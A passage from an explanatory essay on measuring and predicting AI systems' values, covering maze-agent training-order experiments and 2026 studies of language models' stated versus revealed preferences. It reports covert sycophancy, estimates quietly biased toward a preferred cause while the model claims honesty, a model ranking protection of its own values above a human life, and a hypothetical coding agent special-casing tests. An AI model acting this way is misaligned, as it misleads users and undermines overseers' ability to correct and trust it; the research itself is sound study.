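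Training on a second target didn't erase the preference for the first. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on red crosses. When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and left the preference for the new one weak. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to care more about red, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the targets shared no features.

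### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young model these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. The agent's network has 4.8 million parameters, but the method describes its preferences with only ten values, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training changes them. An object's value $v$ is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. When the object is alone in a maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-v})$. Simulated training on a target raises

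$$J = p + \tau h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The first term of $J$ is the chance of reaching the target. The second favours some randomness, which keeps the simulated agent from reaching the target every time. The slope of $J$ with respect to $v$ is $(1 - \tau v)\,p\,(1-p)$, so training stops changing the agent once the target's value reaches $1/\tau$. The best fit to the real agents was $\tau = 0.698$, which gives a final value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the target.

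A table of similarities $M$, which the researchers fitted once for all the agents, determines how each feature shares in the change. If the target has colour $c$ and shape $s$, and was worth $v$ before this stage of training, the value $u_i$ of each feature $i$ changes by

$$\Delta u_i = \alpha\,(M_{ic} + M_{is}), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1/\tau - v}{M_{cc} + M_{ss} + 2M_{cs}}.$$

A feature's similarity to itself, which is in effect its learning rate, is 8.88 for crosses, 4.52 for red and 3.50 for diamonds. The similarities between these features are much smaller: 0.35 for red and diamond, −0.41 for red and cross, and −0.79 for diamond and cross.

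Suppose an agent trains on red diamonds and then on red crosses, every value starts at zero, and each stage runs until the values stop changing. In the first stage, $\alpha$ is 1.43/8.72, or 0.164. The value of red rises to 0.80 and that of diamonds to 0.63, while that of crosses falls to −0.20. A red cross is therefore already worth 0.60 when the second stage begins. Training now has to add only 0.83 instead of 1.43, and part of that goes to red. The final values depend on the order:

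| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

If the agent now has to choose between a blue diamond and a blue cross, the colours cancel out. Among the runs in which it reaches one of them, it should choose the diamond about 56% of the time if it trained on red diamonds first, and the cross about 60% of the time if it trained on red crosses first. Both agents had the same two targets, and each prefers the shape it met first. (The fitted starting values are slightly below zero, which makes both preferences stronger.)

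Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

A stricter test of the method is to predict the results of a kind of training that wasn't used to fit it. The table gives the average error as a KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones. "Last target only" is a version of the method that ignores everything before the final stage.

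| Fitted to | Used to predict | Error | Error if only the last target counts | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the training recipes | The other quarter | 0.153 | 0.207 | 0.368 |
| One-stage training | Two-stage training | 0.185 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| Training without distractors | Training with distractors | 0.154 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

The method therefore removes about half of the error from guessing when it predicts the results of two-stage training from one-stage training, and more than half in the other two cases. When fitted to all the agents, it identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairings if failing to reach either object counted as a possible outcome, and in 79.03% if it did not. The 79.03% is probably the fairer comparison with the 89.73% achieved using each agent's own past choices. At least in these mazes, knowing how an agent was trained was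 nearly as useful for predicting its preferences as knowing its past choices.

Ignoring the order of the stages raised the full method's error only slightly, from 0.1513 to 0.1534 across all agents. Order can reverse particular choices, as in the example, but it explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

### What is lacking for language models

The maze agents don't reason in text, so they can't reason their way out of a preference or reflect on its purpose. Their networks also started from random numbers, whereas a language model has already learned a huge number of characters and associations from human writing before reinforcement learning begins. In this method's terms, that would mean thousands of starting values that nobody has measured.

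Brown and Young knew in advance that an object had a colour and a shape, but nobody has a list of the features relevant to an agent's values. A preference for cream cheese over Brie could be a preference for cheap things, American things or soft things. The earlier experiment with cheese preferences found that documents read beforehand could determine whether the preference was for cheap things or American things. Even with a list of features, fitting the similarities between them took hundreds of agents with known training histories, and no developer can train hundreds of leading models to find out how honesty and caution interact.

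The study also has limits. The researchers trained one type of network, ran each recipe once, and used at most two stages. They also assumed that an object's value is the sum of its parts. Some values don't add up this way, such as an agent's desire to be honest except when a secret protects someone.

### Asking a model what it values

Unlike the maze agents, language models can answer questions about their values. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those answers predict the models' choices. The researchers asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness against privacy, and ranked the values by how often each one won. This ranking gives a model's stated preferences. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which two courses of action favoured different values, and ranked the values again based on the actions the models chose.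 This second ranking gives a model's revealed preferences, the economists' term for preferences inferred from choices.

The researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The result depended heavily on which answers the models were allowed to give. When they had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. That model's correlation rose to about 0.7 when it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers discarded those answers. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

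Forcing a model to choose between two values it ranks about equally may produce an answer that means very little. Excluding such cases leaves the stronger preferences, which do carry over to the dilemmas. However, the models gave neutral answers to 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons, so the improved correlation covers only the comparisons in which they expressed a preference. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, they made too few decisive choices for a reliable ranking.

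The researchers also tried putting a model's own stated ranking into its system prompt before it faced the dilemmas. This helped a few models but made many others less consistent with their rankings, including all the Claude models. If the ranking described what a model cared about, the reminder should have helped or done nothing. A list of 16 abstract words may be too crude to guide a choice. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar prompt improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six.

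*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used games with payoffs for the model and a partner, and consequences for an environment. The games were imaginary, so even the "revealed" preferences are answers about hypothetical situations. The study fitted preferences to the models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict outcomes in the final round of each game. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. The size of the errors for the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model. Differences in planning can't explain the mismatch, because the final round has no later round to plan for.

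### Making models do what they choose

A model's choice is better evidence of its values if the model has to act on it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do, or at least begin, the one they chose. In one experiment, the options were the same task at two lengths, such as sorting 20 words or 40. The models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, like sorting words or converting temperatures, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of work involved the same amount of text. This difference was larger in more capable models.

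In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgements. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user might not want to hear. With other features held constant, having such an answer lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, enough to reduce its chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal question from 50% to about 14%. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids displeasing the user without needing to flatter them.

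The models most preferred "leisure" questions, which Wang and colleagues designed to draw out the kind of text that models write when they can write anything. Reward wouldn't obviously produce this preference, because developers train models mainly to help with ordinary requests. However, the researchers had no base models to compare, so they couldn't tell whether the preference came from predicting human text or from later training. Language models labelled the questions and often disagreed, so some of the apparent preferences may be for something else that tends to accompany a label.

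More capable models had more consistent preferences. They were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. On the questions, the correlation between capability and such cycles was −0.67. Excluding models that tended to pick whichever option came first or second weakened this correlation somewhat. On a set of professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation too weak to distinguish from chance.

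### From choices to performance

Developers can't tell from an agent's preferences between tasks whether it will work less hard on a task it dislikes. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this with five leading models and 72 entities a user might donate to. They had each model choose between every pair of entities, and also rank half of the entities directly. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, so the preferences were consistent.

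The researchers then measured three kinds of behaviour in separate conversations. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the model's advice closely followed its preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused to advise more often when they liked the entities less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). But when the user promised to donate competition winnings to an entity if the model answered reading questions correctly, the model's preferences had little effect on its accuracy. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the two that did better, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred.

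The near-perfect correlation is less impressive than it looks because advice about donations is close to the original question. Both ask the model to pick one of two names. The models were also told that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences.

On longer tasks with tools, including hacking challenges, Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference. That test used only ten entities per model and would have missed a small effect. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum throughout the study, so the results mostly concern quick responses. They suggest that training for helpfulness may overwhelm weak preferences, or that the preferences are learned associations that never worked as goals. If the first explanation is right, the preferences could reappear where the pressure to be helpful is weaker, but the second gives no reason to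 expect this.

Reading questions leave little room to work harder, so Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used tasks where quality can vary a lot. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. For each model, they first ranked outcomes based on its choices, such as those between saving lives in different countries. These rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then told the model that its work was entered in a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. Other language models compared the resulting work without seeing the outcome or any other difference between the prompts.

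| First prompt | Second prompt | Judges preferred the work from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | Winning funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Includes an appeal to do very well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and the preferred outcome had no reliable effect for any model on any task. The same judges noticed the appeal to do well in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so insensitive judging can't explain this. Some of what they noticed was length, though, since the appeal made incident reports 66 words longer on average and judges tended to favour longer reports.

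Models did no better when offered a highly ranked outcome than when offered none. This counts against the explanation that a model that ranks one country above another might still want to save lives in both, and so try equally hard for either. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed, but harmful causes lowered the quality of their work under the same pretence. Training had probably taught the models to oppose the causes Zhou and Ackerman chose, but it is unlikely to have rewarded a model for writing a better essay when the prize went to its favourite country. This fits the idea that a preference affects behaviour mainly in the kinds of situation where training taught the model to act on it.

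### Preferences that leak into answers

Preferences can still influence how a model does a task when its answer brings about the preferred outcome. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would trigger a donation to a bad one. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side would help the good cause. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started with 54 million, revised its assumptions several times while insisting that it was being honest, and settled on 36 million.

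A model can easily produce a biased estimate, because it only has to accept a convenient assumption. To favour a cause through an essay, it would have to write better than it otherwise would, and it may not be able to. These results may therefore differ from those of Zhou and Ackerman because of how directly the model can act on the preference.

The effect also appeared outside artificial bets. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI boom as less likely to collapse when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI. In a smaller, exploratory test, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which is some evidence against the null results on agentic tasks. Betley and colleagues caution that many of the biases are small, and that a model with no measured bias may have no preference about the outcome.

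### Why some studies find stable values

Studies disagree partly because they examine values at different levels of detail. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and AI systems gaining computing power. They asked each question both on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, which suggests that values were stable overall, but 60.8% of the individual outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

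The two results are compatible. For $n$ outcomes whose ranks differ by $d_i$, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

With 50 outcomes and $\rho = 0.96$, the squared differences in rank add up to 833, so a typical outcome can move about four places. The correlation is high because very different outcomes stayed in broadly the same order across contexts. But a high correlation is little help in predicting a choice between two outcomes that are close together in the ranking, which is when someone would need a prediction.

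How much a model values one outcome relative to another varied even more across contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Comparing the extremes of five measurements exaggerates the typical difference. Between two contexts, the ratio typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Some differences concerned serious matters, though. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death when the death was in any of six of the seven world regions. In video scripts it did so for two regions, and in the other three contexts for none.

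Rewording the question affected the models' answers much less than changing the task. In a related experiment on attitudes to countries, Trhlik and colleagues found significant shifts in 37% of comparisons between contexts for one Llama model, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for changes in how randomly the model chose its words. A study that tests only paraphrases can therefore find values stable even when they would shift with the task. Asking the question without any context doesn't solve this, because the answers it produced were among the least typical. Trhlik and colleagues didn't establish whether context changed the models' preferences or only their predictions of what the reader wanted.

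Averaging can also hide variation within a single context. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models the same questions many times. Even with the prompt and the order of options fixed, they found more cycles than random noise around a single ranking could explain. In one cycle, gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

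A model can produce such a cycle by switching between rankings that are each consistent. Suppose it ranks A above B and B above C in a third of its answers, B above C and C above A in another third, and C above A and A above B in the rest. Over many answers, it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as competing perspectives within one model. But describing some models' answers about which city has more people, a factual question, also required several rankings, so separate rankings don't necessarily reflect separate sets of values.

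Forecasters need to specify what they are predicting. An agent's broad priorities seem fairly predictable, as do choices that closely resemble those already measured. It is much harder to predict its choices between closely matched options, its behavior on new kinds of task, and how much effort it puts into its work.

### Reconstructing a model's priorities

Inverse constitution learning is a proposal to use a model's behaviour, explanations and internal activity to infer the priorities it actually follows. These may differ from the priorities in its developer's constitution even if the model was trained on it, because several sets of motives can fit the same training. The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of an agent that pursues it.

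The proposal aims for a hierarchy of values instead of a list of things the model likes. Even one level would be useful, for example if it predicted when a model will put avoiding harm ahead of helping. The hierarchy might be hard to describe in English. An author's style is hard to capture in a list of habits because much depends on how the habits combine, and a model's version of sycophancy might be a similar mixture of seeking approval, following instructions and being unsure.

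Take the coding agent that can either report a wrong test or write a special case to pass it. Suppose developers vary the harm that the special case would do to users, $H$, and the number of tests that would fail without it, $T$, and find that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{report})}{P(\text{special case})} = H - 0.5\,T.$$

With these invented numbers, the agent treats one unit of harm as equal to two failed tests. At $H = 3$ and $T = 6$ it reports the wrong test half the time, and at $H = 5$ with the same $T$, about 88% of the time. This predicts how the agent will act in cases the developers haven't tried, but it doesn't explain why failed tests matter to the agent.

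To find out why, the developers can change one fact at a time and see whether the weight changes. If it drops from 0.5 to zero when the agent learns that nobody will score the run, this suggests that the agent wants a high score, and it will then report the wrong test about 95% of the time at $H = 3$. If the weight drops only when the user says that the tests don't matter, this suggests that the agent wants to please the user. If it doesn't drop at all, this suggests a habit. These inferences depend on whether the agent believes what it is told, which the developers would have to check separately.

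Models' explanations of their answers are weaker evidence, and their quality varies between models. On the giraffe question, Qwen models often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause, while Claude models claimed to be unbiased. Only comparing the two versions of the question exposed Claude's bias. An explanation is stronger evidence if it predicts how the model's answer will change when the prompt changes.

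A model's internal activity could help predict its values where its behaviour and explanations are ambiguous, but it is easy to misread. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes training a probe on a model's activity to predict its preferences over 10,000 tasks. If the model likes mathematics, such a probe might only detect that a task is mathematical. Researchers can check this by changing the context so that the model prefers something else. The probe should still predict the model's preferences if it detects the model's evaluation, but not if it detects only the subject. The evidence would be stronger if pushing the activity in the direction the probe identifies also changed the model's choices.

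Researchers could first try these methods on models whose values they already know. The two models that learned the same cheese preferences for different reasons would be a good test. With only the cheese choices as evidence, a sound method should be inconclusive about whether a model prefers cheap things or American things. With a few choices between a cheap foreign car and an expensive American one, or access to the model's internal activity, it should identify which documents each model was trained on.
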